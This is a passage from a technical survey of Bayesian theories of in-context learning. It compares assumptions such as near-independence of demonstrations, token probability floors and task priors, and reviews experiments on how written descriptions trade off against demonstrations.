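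To give a finite number of demonstrations that suffices, a theorem would also have to assume or prove a limit on how much E_θ varies between prompts. The form of Hoeffding's inequality used in the proof of Lemma 1 cannot provide this limit, because it requires independent terms and each term of E_θ involves all the demonstrations before it.

### Agents and their shared state

*SkillGen* applies the premise to the steps of an agent and calls it "approximate step-wise independence". The input at each step is a goal and the whole history of observations and actions, and the output is the next action. The formula is that of Wies and colleagues, with a step in place of a demonstration.

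The premise is hard to satisfy in this setting because each action changes the state in which the next one takes place. To heat an apple in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent takes the apple, goes to the microwave, opens it and puts the apple inside. Suppose "put apple in microwave" follows "open microwave" nine times in ten. Even compared with a uniform choice among the game's 13 kinds of action, that gives a c₁ of at most 0.085. The inputs are even more dependent, since each contains the entire history and so repeats the previous input with a little added. This amounts to the case of the repeated string at every step.

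The method also relies on this dependence. It builds a graph of which actions tend to follow which, and at each step it retrieves advice that matches the agent's latest action. For "go to cabinet", the graph lists "open cabinet" as a likely next action.

The theoretical claim in *SkillGen* is that removing irrelevant steps from a prompt preserves or improves the separation between tasks. Besides near-independence and a floor on the probability of each action, the proof assumes a "uniform residual token bias": in the irrelevant part of the prompt, every rival task gives each action at least as high a probability as the true task does. The argument is short. The likelihood ratio of the full prompt is the product of a ratio for the focused part and a ratio for the irrelevant part. By assumption, the irrelevant part's ratio is at least 1, so

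$$\frac{p(\text{focused} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{focused} \mid \theta^*)} \;\le\; \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

The conclusion adds little to the assumption, since removing the irrelevant steps cannot hurt if they never favour the true task over any rival. Finding those steps would require knowing the true task and the probabilities under its rivals, but the method selects actions by how much they contribute to progress towards the goal. A step can be useless for progress and still be good evidence of the task, or useful for progress but poor evidence.

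The proof also treats the split of the prompt as exact, although near-independence justifies only an approximate split. With one cut between the two parts, the focused ratio could exceed the full ratio by a factor of 1/c₁². When c₁ is 0.95, this factor is 1.11, rising to 2.8 with ten cuts. When c₁ is 0.085, it is 138 with just one cut. The theorem's separation condition applies to the whole prompt, but Lemma 1 requires that much separation from each demonstration.

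The premise would hold much better if each demonstration were a whole attempt. Two attempts at different chores in different rooms are plausibly nearly independent once the task is known, and the dependence between steps would fall inside a demonstration. The attempts would need a delimiter that does not also occur between steps.

The method works well for writing prompts. The tests covered ALFWorld, the navigation game BabyAI and the science game ScienceWorld, each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In all nine combinations, the method's success rate matched or exceeded the best of six other prompting methods. The largest gain was on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 22.4 to 55.2 per cent. On BabyAI with Qwen-Turbo, the best competitor tied at 45.5 per cent. Retrieving advice that suited the latest action, instead of supplying all the advice at once, raised success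 by 3.0 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on ScienceWorld. These results don't measure c₁, but the gain from retrieval is what one would expect if the best next action depends on the last one.

### Theories that allow dependence

The near-independence premise covers two difficulties. Parts of a real document depend on one another, and people assemble prompts from demonstrations that don't depend on one another in that way. Other theories mostly address the dependence within documents and assume that prompts resemble the training text.

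Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, study demonstrations that include intermediate reasoning. Each demonstration is a chain that runs from an input through a fixed number of steps to an answer, and each step may depend on the task and on all earlier steps in that chain. With one step, each demonstration is an ordinary input-output pair.

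In the basic version, the demonstrations are independent given the task, and so are the examples that make up each pretraining document. A prompt then looks like the opening of a pretraining document, so it has no unnatural joins and c₁ equals 1 by construction. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of tasks, the error due to prompting shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn), where n is the number of demonstrations. Here λ = 1 − ρ, where ρ is the overlap between the true task and the closest task that gives different answers. In the film-review example with coin-flip labels, λ is 0.106, and 44 demonstrations reduce the bound by a factor of 100. The theorem requires only that λ be positive, so it has no counterpart to the 86.6-nat threshold.

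The theorem also treats tasks with the same answer to every question as equivalent, and requires no separation between them. Hu and colleagues give the example of Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which reach the same answers by different steps. The same rule would remove the main drawback of giving each film reviewer a separate task, because reviewers who assign the same labels would not need to be distinguishable.

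Hu and colleagues list the assumption that demonstrations are independent as a limitation, and relax it in an appendix. They point out that someone who writes a list of animals tends to start with cats and dogs and reach panthers and meerkats later. In the more general model, the hidden goal of each reasoning step may depend on the goals of all earlier demonstrations, and a new input may depend directly on the earlier demonstrations. This allows a second arithmetic problem to be a harder version of the first.

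For a perfectly pretrained model and a prompt with positive probability under the pretraining distribution, the output is provably still the posterior-weighted average of the tasks' predictions. However, each task's prediction now depends on the whole prompt, rather than only on the test input as in the independent version. Demonstrations can therefore affect the answer both by changing the posterior over tasks and by changing the prediction within a task. The near-independence premise nearly eliminates the second effect.

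The averaging formula and the analysis of pretraining extend to dependent demonstrations, but Hu and colleagues prove the exponential rate only for independent ones. A similar rate would hold for dependent demonstrations if, after any possible history, the distributions of the next demonstration under the true task and a rival had an overlap of at most ρ < 1. Multiplying these bounds over n demonstrations limits the total overlap to ρⁿ, as in the independent case. Demonstrations can therefore depend on earlier ones, provided each still adds new evidence about the task.

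The two conditions differ when tasks repeat demonstrations. Suppose the film-review task and its coin-flip rival both repeat an earlier demonstration half the time. The repeats are equally probable under both tasks and add no evidence, so the conditional overlap rises from 0.894 to about 0.947, and the number of demonstrations required roughly doubles. Under the near-independence premise, the same task has no positive c₁, so the theorem does not apply to it. However, the overlap argument requires the whole prompt, including the repeats, to come from the task's own distribution, so it does not cover prompts assembled from unrelated documents.

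Generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data, can allow for dependence between all the tokens. In *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that independent input-label pairs are unrealistic for language. In their model, each token depends on the topic and on every earlier token. Their proof handles this dependence with "ghost sequences", auxiliary sequences that let them take expectations one token at a time.

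With K pretraining topics, N sequences per topic and T tokens per sequence, their bound on the average prediction loss for familiar topics shrinks roughly as 1/√(KNT). New topics add a term of order 1/√(KT_p), where T_p is the length of the prompt in tokens. Reducing that term by a factor of ten takes a prompt 100 times as long, so it shrinks much more slowly than the exponential rates for identifying a task. The familiar-topic part of the bound does not shrink as the prompt gets longer.

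Gong and colleagues also bound a different quantity. Their loss compares the model's next-token distribution with the true one, both conditional on the topic, so the bound does not cover inferring the topic from the prompt. Because T_p counts tokens, the bound is the same for one long demonstration as for ten short ones of the same total length.

Experiments tested these trends by training GPT-2 on versions of GINC with 10, 20 or 30 topics. Performance improved with more topics, more and longer training sequences, and longer prompts (from 48 to 160 tokens). These improvements are in the direction the bound predicts, but a theory based on identifying the task also predicts that longer prompts help.

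## The premise that every token has a minimum probability

The token probability floor of Wies and colleagues requires every task to give every token a probability above c₂ in every context. Like near-independence, the premise covers every string, so the least likely token in the least suitable context determines c₂ for the whole mixture. Wies and colleagues argue that in-context learning would be impossible without a floor, because the prompt might have probability zero. This claim is too strong, because most uses of the floor in their proof need a lower bound only under the true task.

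### What the floor does in the proof

**The premise keeps the prompt's probability above zero.** Suppose biographies never have a line break after a nationality. The prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie then has probability zero under the biography task. If a rival task allows the line break, all the posterior weight goes to rivals, and no later demonstration can restore the right task. If no task allows it, the posterior is undefined. Zero probability under a rival task is harmless, because it only removes a wrong task from the average.

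The floor on token probabilities limits how much evidence one demonstration can provide, so the log-likelihood ratio stays within a bounded interval, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. The true task's floor limits how far a demonstration can favour a rival, and the rivals' floor limits how far it can favour the true task. Strong evidence for the true task would do no harm, so the proof needs the second limit only because Hoeffding's inequality requires both ends of the interval.

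**The premise limits how strongly a delimiter or a wrong label can favour a rival task over the true one.** For a delimiter, only the minimum probability under the true task matters, because a line break favours a rival only if it is less probable under the true task than under the rival. For a wrong label, the proof substitutes the correct label under both tasks, which requires a minimum under both. The proof could instead leave the labels out of the evidence. A wrong label would then favour a rival by at most ln(1/c₂), whatever the rival's minimum, and the inputs alone would have to separate the tasks. This would lose little, because the separation condition already makes the inputs supply nearly all the evidence.

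### Demonstrations of eight tokens or fewer

Token probabilities add up to 1, so the floor c₂ must be below one over the vocabulary size. The floor also limits the KL divergence between two tasks on a demonstration of T tokens to at most T ln(1/c₂). Lemma 1 requires this divergence to exceed 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)), which is at least 8 ln(1/c₂), so two tasks can meet the condition only if a demonstration has more than eight tokens.

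This excludes the standard example of in-context learning, since "Albert Einstein was German" has four words. It also excludes three of the four demonstration lengths used in the GINC experiments (3, 5, 8 and 10 tokens).

The true minimum can be much higher than nine, because a high floor leaves little probability with which tasks can differ. Two tasks differ most when each puts all its spare probability on one token and they choose different tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the KL divergence per token is then

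$$(1 - Vc_2)\,\ln\frac{1-(V-1)c_2}{c_2}.$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and full independence (c₁ = 1), this gives:

| Floor, as a share of 1/50,000 | Separation required (nats) | Largest KL divergence per token (nats) | Shortest possible demonstration (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 87.4 | 0.86 | 102 |
| 1/2 | 92.1 | 5.4 | 18 |
| 1/10 | 105.0 | 11.7 | 9 |
| 1/1,000 | 141.8 | 17.7 | 9 |

Even in the last two rows, a nine-token demonstration qualifies only if nearly every token has the minimum probability under the rival.

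The number eight comes from the proof's penalties and the margin it leaves for unlucky samples. With correct labels and a smaller margin, the same argument can cover two-token demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

### Demonstrations that a rival makes impossible

The minimum probability excludes the easiest case, in which a single demonstration eliminates a task. For example, "Australia → Sydney" cannot eliminate the capital-naming task, because every task must give "Sydney" some probability.

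Adding a minimum token probability hardly affects the Bayes-optimal predictor. With a minimum of one in 500,000, the demonstration "Australia → Sydney" still changes the odds between the capital and largest-city tasks by a factor of about 450,000. But if a quarter of the countries have a capital that isn't their largest city, the KL divergence between the tasks is only about 2.9 nats per demonstration, and Lemma 1 requires 105 nats.

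Lowering the minimum probability c₂ doesn't make the condition easier to meet. A token whose probability under the rival is close to c₂ contributes about ln(1/c₂) nats, and the threshold is 8 ln(1/c₂), so both grow in proportion. As c₂ approaches zero, the condition in effect requires the average demonstration to contain at least eight tokens that have zero probability under the rival, although one such token is enough to refute the rival.

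Some limit of this kind is useful, however, in a theorem stated in terms of KL divergence. Suppose a rival matches the true task except that it gives zero probability to a demonstration that the true task produces one time in a million. The KL divergence is infinite, yet a prompt needs about three million demonstrations to have a 95 per cent chance of including the one that rules out the rival. The minimum probability limits how much a rare event can contribute to the KL divergence, which is why the fluctuation term in Lemma 1 depends on the ratio of T ln(1/c₂) to κ.

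### Whether tasks and models have a floor

The premise is that each task gives every token a minimum probability, and a language model's positive outputs don't establish this. The model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token gets a positive probability, apart from rounding. The model approximates the mixture of the tasks, which gives a token positive probability as long as any one task does. It can therefore give "Sydney" a positive probability even if a capital-naming task forbids it.

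Knowing that every token has a positive probability also doesn't give a useful value for c₂. A token whose score is 30 below the highest has a probability of at most e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If c₂ were that small, the separation condition would require at least 240 nats. The premise about pretraining doesn't help either, because it limits the absolute error of each probability. A model accurate to within 0.01 satisfies it whether a token's true probability is zero or one in 50,000.

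Typing errors are probably the best defence of the premise. If writers in every task replaced one token in 1,000 with a token drawn at random, the minimum probability would be one in 50 million, as in the last row of the table. A floor that low is believable, but it makes the bound worse. For demonstrations of 20 tokens that supply 150 nats each, the printed fluctuation term is 268 demonstrations, up from 100 at the highest conceivable floor.

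### Lower bounds under the true task only

Xie and colleagues require almost no minimum probabilities under the rival tasks. Their assumptions about transitions and emissions set a minimum under the true task, but their proof drops any rival that gives the prompt probability zero, since such a rival has no effect on the prediction. The one exception is that every task must give each delimiter state a minimum probability of starting a document.

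The size of the true task's minimum token probability doesn't matter to the theorem. It enters only through the probability of the test input, which contributes one term however many demonstrations the prompt has. That term goes to zero when divided by the number of demonstrations, n, as n grows. The minimum probabilities of delimiter states and start states remain in the distinguishability condition because every demonstration contributes them again.

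The condition needs no special treatment for demonstrations that are impossible under a rival task. If the rival gives zero probability to something the true task produces, the left side of the condition is infinite and the condition holds. But the theorem's conclusion is the same whether the rival gives zero probability to a quarter of the demonstrations or to one in a million.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, put lower bounds on just two kinds of event. They combine the tasks' hidden Markov models into one large model in which each task has its own start state and a delimiter always leads to a start state. Let ε_r be the lower bound on the probability of emitting the delimiter, and ε_d the lower bound on the probability of moving to the task's start state. Their separation condition is

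$$\mathrm{KL} > \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_r\,\varepsilon_d}.$$

If ε_r and ε_d are both 0.1, each demonstration must supply 4.6 nats, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and a short demonstration can do so. The film-review task supplies only 0.368 nats per demonstration, so it would still need ε_r ε_d to exceed 0.69. The result depends on a strict premise about delimiters. As long as the text stays within one task, which the proof assumes, each line must restart from the same state and be independent of the lines before it.

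Their theorem compares the Bayes-optimal prediction with kernel regression, a weighted vote in which each demonstration supports its own label:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i e(y_i)\,K(x_{\text{test}}, x_i)}{\sum_i K(x_{\text{test}}, x_i)}.$$

Here K measures the similarity of two inputs, and e(yᵢ) is a vector with a 1 for label yᵢ and 0 for every other label. Adding demonstrations shrinks only part of the difference between the two predictions. The rest depends on how much the task's text differs from pretraining text in general. A vote of this kind also cannot produce a label that no demonstration contains, so it cannot output "Polish" if the only labels shown are "German" and "Indian".

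The proof by Han and colleagues has two errors in the step that bounds the posterior of the true task. It applies a concentration inequality to the log-likelihood ratios without limiting their range, which has no limit unless token probabilities have a minimum. It also lets the deviation of a sum of n terms shrink as 1/√n, when it should grow as √n. The law of large numbers still shows that the posterior concentrates in the limit, under a much milder condition than Wies and colleagues require, but it does not give the number of demonstrations needed.

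Their experiments test the voting idea but not the separation condition. They averaged the labels in the prompt using the attention weights of a single head in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best head matched the model's own prediction 89.2 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement comes from selecting the best of 448 heads on a task with only two labels. On five other tasks, the best head matched between 63 and 84 per cent of the model's outputs.

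### Overlap instead of KL divergence

Li and colleagues get a finite count with no floor under any task. They measure separation by the squared Hellinger distance, which equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the overlap between two tasks. The central step takes one line. Suppose the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, and the demonstrations have probability p under the true task and q under the rival. Since p + q is at least 2√(pq), the rival's posterior satisfies

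$$\frac{q}{p+q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}}.$$

Averaging the right side over prompts from the true task gives half the sum of √(pq), which is ½ρⁿ for n independent demonstrations. This bound holds even if q is zero. If the true task is to name a country's largest city, the rival is to name its capital, and the answers differ for a quarter of countries, then ρ is 0.75. The bound is exact in this case, because the rival's posterior stays at one half until a country appears for which the answers differ, then falls to zero. Fourteen demonstrations bring its average posterior below 1 per cent. For the rival that forbids one demonstration in a million, ρ is 0.9999995, and the bound correctly implies that millions of demonstrations are needed.

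*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tasks separated in Hellinger distance are also separated in KL divergence. However, a large KL divergence does not guarantee a large Hellinger distance, as the one-in-a-million rival illustrates. The overlap ρ can also be used to estimate the number of demonstrations needed when one task is rarer than the other. Pensia and colleagues prove that if the target error δ is no larger than the square of the rarer task's prior, this number is ln(1/δ)/(1 − ρ) up to constant factors. Their result holds for any two discrete distributions with 1 − ρ at most 1/8, even if they assign zero probability to some outcomes.

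In exchange, Li and colleagues assume that every task gives the jump from one demonstration to the next the same probability, so the delimiter's effect, which the minimum token probability had limited, is zero. They also assume that each output depends only on its own input. Their bound is on the error averaged over prompts, whereas Lemma 1 limits the share of prompts that fail.

A guarantee for most prompts is available by nearly the same route. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) uses a result of this type, which it credits to Zhang (2006), to compare models of an environment. The method halves each log-likelihood ratio before exponentiating it. For n independent demonstrations from the true task, the square root of the likelihood ratio has mean ρⁿ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds ρⁿ/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and doubling, with probability at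 least 1 − δ,

$$\ln\frac{p(S_n\mid\theta)}{p(S_n\mid\theta^*)} \;\le\; -2n\ln\frac{1}{\rho} + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

This method uses no limit on the log ratios. For the film-review task, starting from even odds, 48 demonstrations are enough for a 99 per cent posterior in 95 per cent of prompts. The exact number is 27, while the fluctuation term in Lemma 1 gave 16.6 million. Covering 1,000 equally distant rivals at once means dividing δ by 1,000, which adds about 62 demonstrations. The method also works for dependent data, provided each new observation separates the candidates given the history. In the reinforcement-learning paper, for example, the data come from an agent whose choices depend on what it has already seen.

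The minimum probability is harder to drop for delimiters. If a line break could have probability 0.1 under the true task and 1 under the rival, it would reduce the evidence for the true task by 2.3 nats per demonstration, far more than the 0.22 nats that the film-review labels supply in this bound. If the rival's probability for the line break is at most 10 per cent higher than the true task's, the reduction is at most 0.095 nats, and the number of demonstrations required rises from 48 to 83. A useful theorem for tasks like this one therefore doesn't need a minimum probability for every token, but it does need the tasks to have nearly the same probabilities for delimiters.

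This argument assumes that the closest rival is a fixed distance away. A continuous range of tasks has no closest rival, so the usual remedy is to require only that the posterior settle near the truth. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) uses a lemma from Ghosal and colleagues that limits probability ratios only for candidates close to the true distribution. These candidates must not put any outcome's probability too far below its true value, but distant candidates can assign zero probability to any outcome. If the prior puts enough weight near the truth, the combined likelihood of the nearby candidates stays high enough to outweigh the distant ones. The lemma holds for finite samples, but its constant is unspecified, so it gives a rate and no usable number.

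*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) makes even weaker assumptions, requiring neither a minimum probability nor a gap between tasks. Prior-data fitted networks train on many datasets drawn from a chosen prior, then make predictions for a new dataset in context, with its rows serving as demonstrations. The paper proves that their ideal predictions converge whenever the posterior over tasks concentrates in Hellinger distance, for numerical outputs as well as labels. The proof gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to calculate how many rows are needed.

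## Task frequency and written instructions

A task that was rare in pretraining needs more demonstrations. In the film-review example, every tenfold fall in the true task's prior adds about six to the average number needed, so a prior of one in a million brings it to 50. This addition is fixed and doesn't grow as more demonstrations follow. A written instruction can make the extra demonstrations unnecessary by raising the true task's odds before the first demonstration.

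### The prior floor

Wies and colleagues assume that every task has a prior of at least c₃, so a task's rarity adds at most ln(1/c₃) nats to the evidence required. In the numerical example with a separation of 100 nats, each demonstration contributes 6.7 nats to the bound after the penalties. If c₃ is 0.001, rarity accounts for about one of the 34 demonstrations in the evidence term. The fluctuation term already requires 225 demonstrations, so rarity alone would not change the number required unless the prior were below about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

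The floor has a larger effect through the number of tasks it permits, since at most 1/c₃ tasks can each have a prior of at least c₃. When the proof covers every rival in the same prompt, a tenfold lower floor adds about 170 demonstrations at 100 nats. These demonstrations are added because many rivals are possible, and their number would be the same if the true task were common. The number added because the true task is rare depends only on that task's own prior. Wies and colleagues impose the floor on all tasks so that one demonstration count can apply to the whole class.

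### A threshold for demonstrations to help

*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* criticises a 2023 proof by Jiang for implying that demonstrations always make the task less ambiguous. Experiments often contradict this, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to Jiang ignoring unequal task priors. It does not extend this criticism to Wies and colleagues, and cites their lower bound on task priors as a premise similar to its own.

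Ambiguity here means 1 minus the posterior of the most probable task. The invented mixture of nationality and occupation tasks shows how a demonstration can increase it. The nationality task has a prior of 0.2, so the ambiguity starts at 0.20. "Albert Einstein was German" raises that task's posterior to 0.69, and the ambiguity rises to 0.31. A second such line lowers it to 0.05. The first demonstration still helps, because it makes the correct task the most probable one, though with less confidence than the wrong task had before. The paper also proves that ambiguity cannot rise on average if the mixture generates the next demonstration. In this example the average falls from 0.20 to 0.10, because most lines the mixture would generate confirm the occupation task.

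The paper's own theorem assumes that no task's prior is more than R times another's. It also assumes that text before a delimiter changes the log-probability of any later token by at most φ, under any one task. For n demonstrations and a maximum context of L tokens, the error in the probability of an answer is at most

$$\text{pretraining error} \;+\; O(r\varphi) \;+\; \left(e^{2L\varphi}\, R\, \varepsilon\right)^{n} A(x),$$

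where r is the length of the answer in tokens and A(x) is the ambiguity of the test input alone. The quantity ε measures how ambiguous the demonstrations are when read one at a time:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1-A(x)}\;\max_i \frac{A(x_i,y_i)}{1-A(x_i,y_i)}.$$

Demonstrations shrink the last term only if e^(2Lφ)Rε is below 1. The paper simplifies this condition to ε < 1/R, which leaves out the dependence between demonstrations. If R is 10, φ is 0.001 and the context holds 1,000 tokens, the simplified condition requires ε below 0.1, but the full condition requires ε below 0.014. To meet the full condition with a test input of ambiguity 0.5, each demonstration would have to identify the task by itself with more than 99 per cent probability. The pretraining term becomes small only when the number of training tokens far exceeds the vocabulary size raised to the power 4(L + 2), which is about 10⁴¹³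 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 20 tokens.

The factor Rⁿ suggests that unequal priors cost something at every demonstration, whereas Bayes' rule applies the prior once. The difference comes from how the proof measures evidence. Take one rival θ and independent demonstrations, and let oᵢ be the rival's odds after demonstration i alone and oₓ its odds after the test input alone. Each of these already includes the prior, so multiplying them counts the prior n + 1 times. The exact posterior odds correct for this:

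$$\frac{p(\theta\mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid \text{prompt})} = o_x \prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i \;\times \left(\frac{p(\theta^*)}{p(\theta)}\right)^{n}.$$

The correction raises the rival's odds only when the true task is more common than the rival. Suppose the true task has prior 0.9, the rival has prior 0.1, and the demonstrations are equally probable under both. Each demonstration alone then appears to favour the true task by nine to one, but only because of the prior. Multiplying the rival's odds by R = 9 correctly cancels this advantage.

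When the priors are reversed, the correction lowers the rival's odds, but the theorem still multiplies by R. If every demonstration and the test input are 20 times as probable under the true task as under the rival, the rival's exact odds fall by a factor of 20 with each demonstration, while the theorem's bound grows by a factor of 5.9. The threshold therefore does not show that a rare task needs more informative demonstrations.

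The theorem also leaves out the cases in which rarity matters most. It assumes that the test input alone makes the intended task the most probable one, and that each demonstration alone also favours that task. In the invented mixture, "Marie Curie was" favours occupation, so the theorem does not cover a prompt that asks for her nationality. Nor does it cover the film-review example, because a single label that disagrees with its review favours the rival task.

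### An instruction as evidence

An instruction such as "Label each review by sentiment" adds another factor to the likelihood ratio. If it is 1,000 times as probable under the sentiment task as under the rival, it supplies 6.9 nats, which exactly offsets a prior disadvantage of 1,000 to 1. The number of demonstrations the instruction replaces depends on how much information each one supplies. It replaces about 19 in the film-review example, but would replace 138 if each supplied only 0.05 nats.

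*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* measures this value by prediction error, a measure that also works when tasks vary continuously. A description is worth k demonstrations if a predictor without it needs k more demonstrations to reach the same expected error as a predictor with it. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior's effective sample size expresses its information as a number of observations.

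The theoretical results concern linear regression. A task is a list of d coefficients, each with prior mean 0 and variance τ₀². Inputs are standard normal, and each output has noise of variance 1. The description gives a value for each coefficient, and the true coefficients vary around these values with variance 1/c. The precision c measures how specific the description is.

A short calculation gives the value of a reliable description when little is known beforehand:

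1. With the description and no demonstrations, the expected squared error is d/c.
2. With t demonstrations and no description, the error is d/(t − d − 1), provided that t is greater than d + 1.
3. The two are equal when t = c + d + 1.

If the demonstrations gave equal information about every direction, the error in step 2 would be d/t and the description would be worth c demonstrations. Random inputs cover some directions poorly, and it takes another d + 1 demonstrations to make up for this. With five coefficients, τ₀² = 10 and c = 100, the exact value is 105.9 demonstrations, close to the formula's 106. For a vague description with c = 1, the exact value is 5.9 and the formula gives 7.

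The description loses a little value as the number of demonstrations grows. After 100 demonstrations, it is worth as much as 103 more. In the limit, it is worth 99.9 demonstrations, which is the precision it adds to the prior, c − 1/τ₀².

Leaving out one coefficient greatly reduces a description's initial value. A description of four of the five coefficients, each with c = 100, is worth only 4.6 demonstrations at first, because nearly all the error comes from the missing coefficient. Demonstrations then reduce that error, and after 100 of them the same description is worth 68.5.

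### Descriptions that may be wrong

An instruction can be out of date or meant for another task. Suppose the description is relevant with probability q, and otherwise has nothing to do with the true coefficients. Before any demonstrations, the best predictor multiplies the described coefficients by q, and its error is

$$d\left[(1-q^2)\,\tau_0^2 + \frac{q^2}{c}\right].$$

The first part remains no matter how specific the description is. With q = 0.9 and the values above, the error is 9.5, compared with 50 without a description and 0.05 with a reliable one. Fewer than five demonstrations without a description also reduce the error to 9.5, so the description is worth at most about 4.7 demonstrations. Raising c from 1 to 100 increases its value only from 4.1 to 4.7 demonstrations, whereas the value of a reliable description rises eighteenfold.

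The exact cap depends on the regression model, but under squared error a cap exists whatever the shape of the priors. If a description has a 10 per cent chance of being irrelevant, at least 10 per cent of the error the predictor would have without it remains. Squared error weights occasional large mistakes heavily, so a user who cared only about typical performance would value the description more.

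Demonstrations remove the cap by showing whether the description fits. In the example, the description's value stays near 4.7 for the first few demonstrations, then rises to 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100. The rise starts only at about five because, with fewer demonstrations than coefficients, some directions remain undetermined and cases where the description is wrong still dominate the error. A reliable but vague description with c of about 0.52 is also worth 4.7 at the start, but its value falls to 0.45 after 100 demonstrations. The paper therefore recommends pairing an instruction that may be wrong with demonstrations that let the model check it.

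### What trained transformers do with a description

The same paper trained 9.5-million-parameter transformers on this regression problem, with separate networks for different precisions and reliabilities. A special token gave the described coefficients but not c or q, so each network had to learn both from its training data. When the prompt contained no demonstrations, the description's value to the networks was within 0.3 demonstrations of its value to the Bayes-optimal predictor in all but one setting. The exception was the most valuable description (c = 10, q = 1), which was worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

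Networks weighted descriptions at test time according to how reliable descriptions had been in training. Those trained with q = 0.9 discounted descriptions even when every test description was relevant, and got only 60 per cent of the possible value. Networks trained with q = 1 did well without demonstrations even when one test description in ten was irrelevant, but with six or more demonstrations the description increased their average error. A predictor that assigns zero prior probability to a description being irrelevant cannot learn from demonstrations that it is. Networks trained with 1 per cent irrelevant descriptions did not have this problem.

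A prompt can also convey a prior through examples of other tasks. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, placed 20 small datasets before the target dataset. Each dataset had its own coefficients, drawn from a common prior whose mean changed between prompts. A small transformer closely matched a Bayesian predictor that inferred this prior from the same datasets, as long as the mean lay within the training range. Zhu and colleagues could thus change the network's prior without changing its weights.

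### Language models with and without reasoning

Pretrained language models have not trained on these regression tasks, so *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* stated the description's precision in the prompt. The prompt contained a few numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 60, and the model had to predict the next one. The description gave an estimate of the distribution's mean and the standard deviation of that estimate. An estimate with a standard deviation of 10 is as precise as the average of 36 demonstrations.

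The table gives the median value of this description over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. The reference is a Bayesian predictor that uses the information stated in the prompt. In the last column, the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and one description in ten was in fact irrelevant.

| Predictor | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and a 10% chance of irrelevance |
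|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 28 | 3.2 |

(For the first six rows the reference applies to both modes, since it does no reasoning. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run.)

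No model got even a third of the available value without reasoning, but three matched the reference with it. Two entries are undefined because these models average long lists of numbers poorly, so their error without a description never falls as low as their error with one. Qwen3.5 9B's predictions with the description were nearly optimal, while gpt-oss-20b made large arithmetic errors in about 2 per cent of its replies. The two runs of each open-weight model also differed in software and other settings, whereas the Claude Opus 4.6 runs differed only in the reasoning setting.

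A control condition showed that the models used the stated precision and did not simply benefit from a good estimate. The researchers kept the same estimates but stated a standard deviation of 30, which made them appear only as precise as four demonstrations. The reference's value fell to 13.7, and the values for the three best models fell to between 11 and 14.

Nearly all the value in the last column comes from noticing when the demonstrations contradict the description. A predictor that kept the chance of relevance at 90 per cent would get 0.3. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got about 1.

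The models' behaviour depended on how completely the prompt specified what would follow if the description was wrong. When the prompt described the mean in that case as "unknown", most models averaged the two possibilities, weighted by the stated probabilities, and ignored the evidence. This was partly because the prompt omitted information that Bayes' rule requires, namely how probable the demonstrations are if the description is wrong. When a version with a stated reliability of 50 per cent included the range from which the mean would otherwise come, the share of GPT-6 Sol's replies close to the reference rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

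Informal wording caused a similar problem. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was told that the mean was "about" one value, "give or take" another, it repeated the first value in 71 per cent of the replies for which it had reasoned. This was not strictly an error, because the phrase does not define a probability distribution, but most real instructions are at least as vague.

In a further test, the task was to infer which of 60 equally likely rules sorted messages into two folders. Each rule required two properties, such as requesting a payment and concerning travel. A written note that named one of the two properties left 20 possible rules, and a more specific note left two.

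The broad note cuts the 60 possible rules to 20, which gives ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of information about the rule. Before any demonstrations, this doesn't improve prediction, because for any message a quarter of the 20 remaining rules pick the first folder, the same share as among all 60. After two demonstrations, the broad note is worth 1.4. The specific note is worth 3.7 before any demonstrations and 11.4 after two. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol gained 9.9 and 9.5 from it, which is close to the Bayesian value even though they had to work out for themselves which rules each note allowed.

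### Unfamiliar instructions

The model in the previous sections assigns a nonzero probability even to a wrong description. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* considers instructions that pretraining never paired with the intended task, though their words may be common elsewhere. For example, "revert" can mean "reply" in Indian English but means "undo" in programming, so the pretraining data might never use it in requests to draft a reply.

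The paper distinguishes seven prompt formats. Six combine three ways of placing the instruction with whether pretraining ever paired it with the task:

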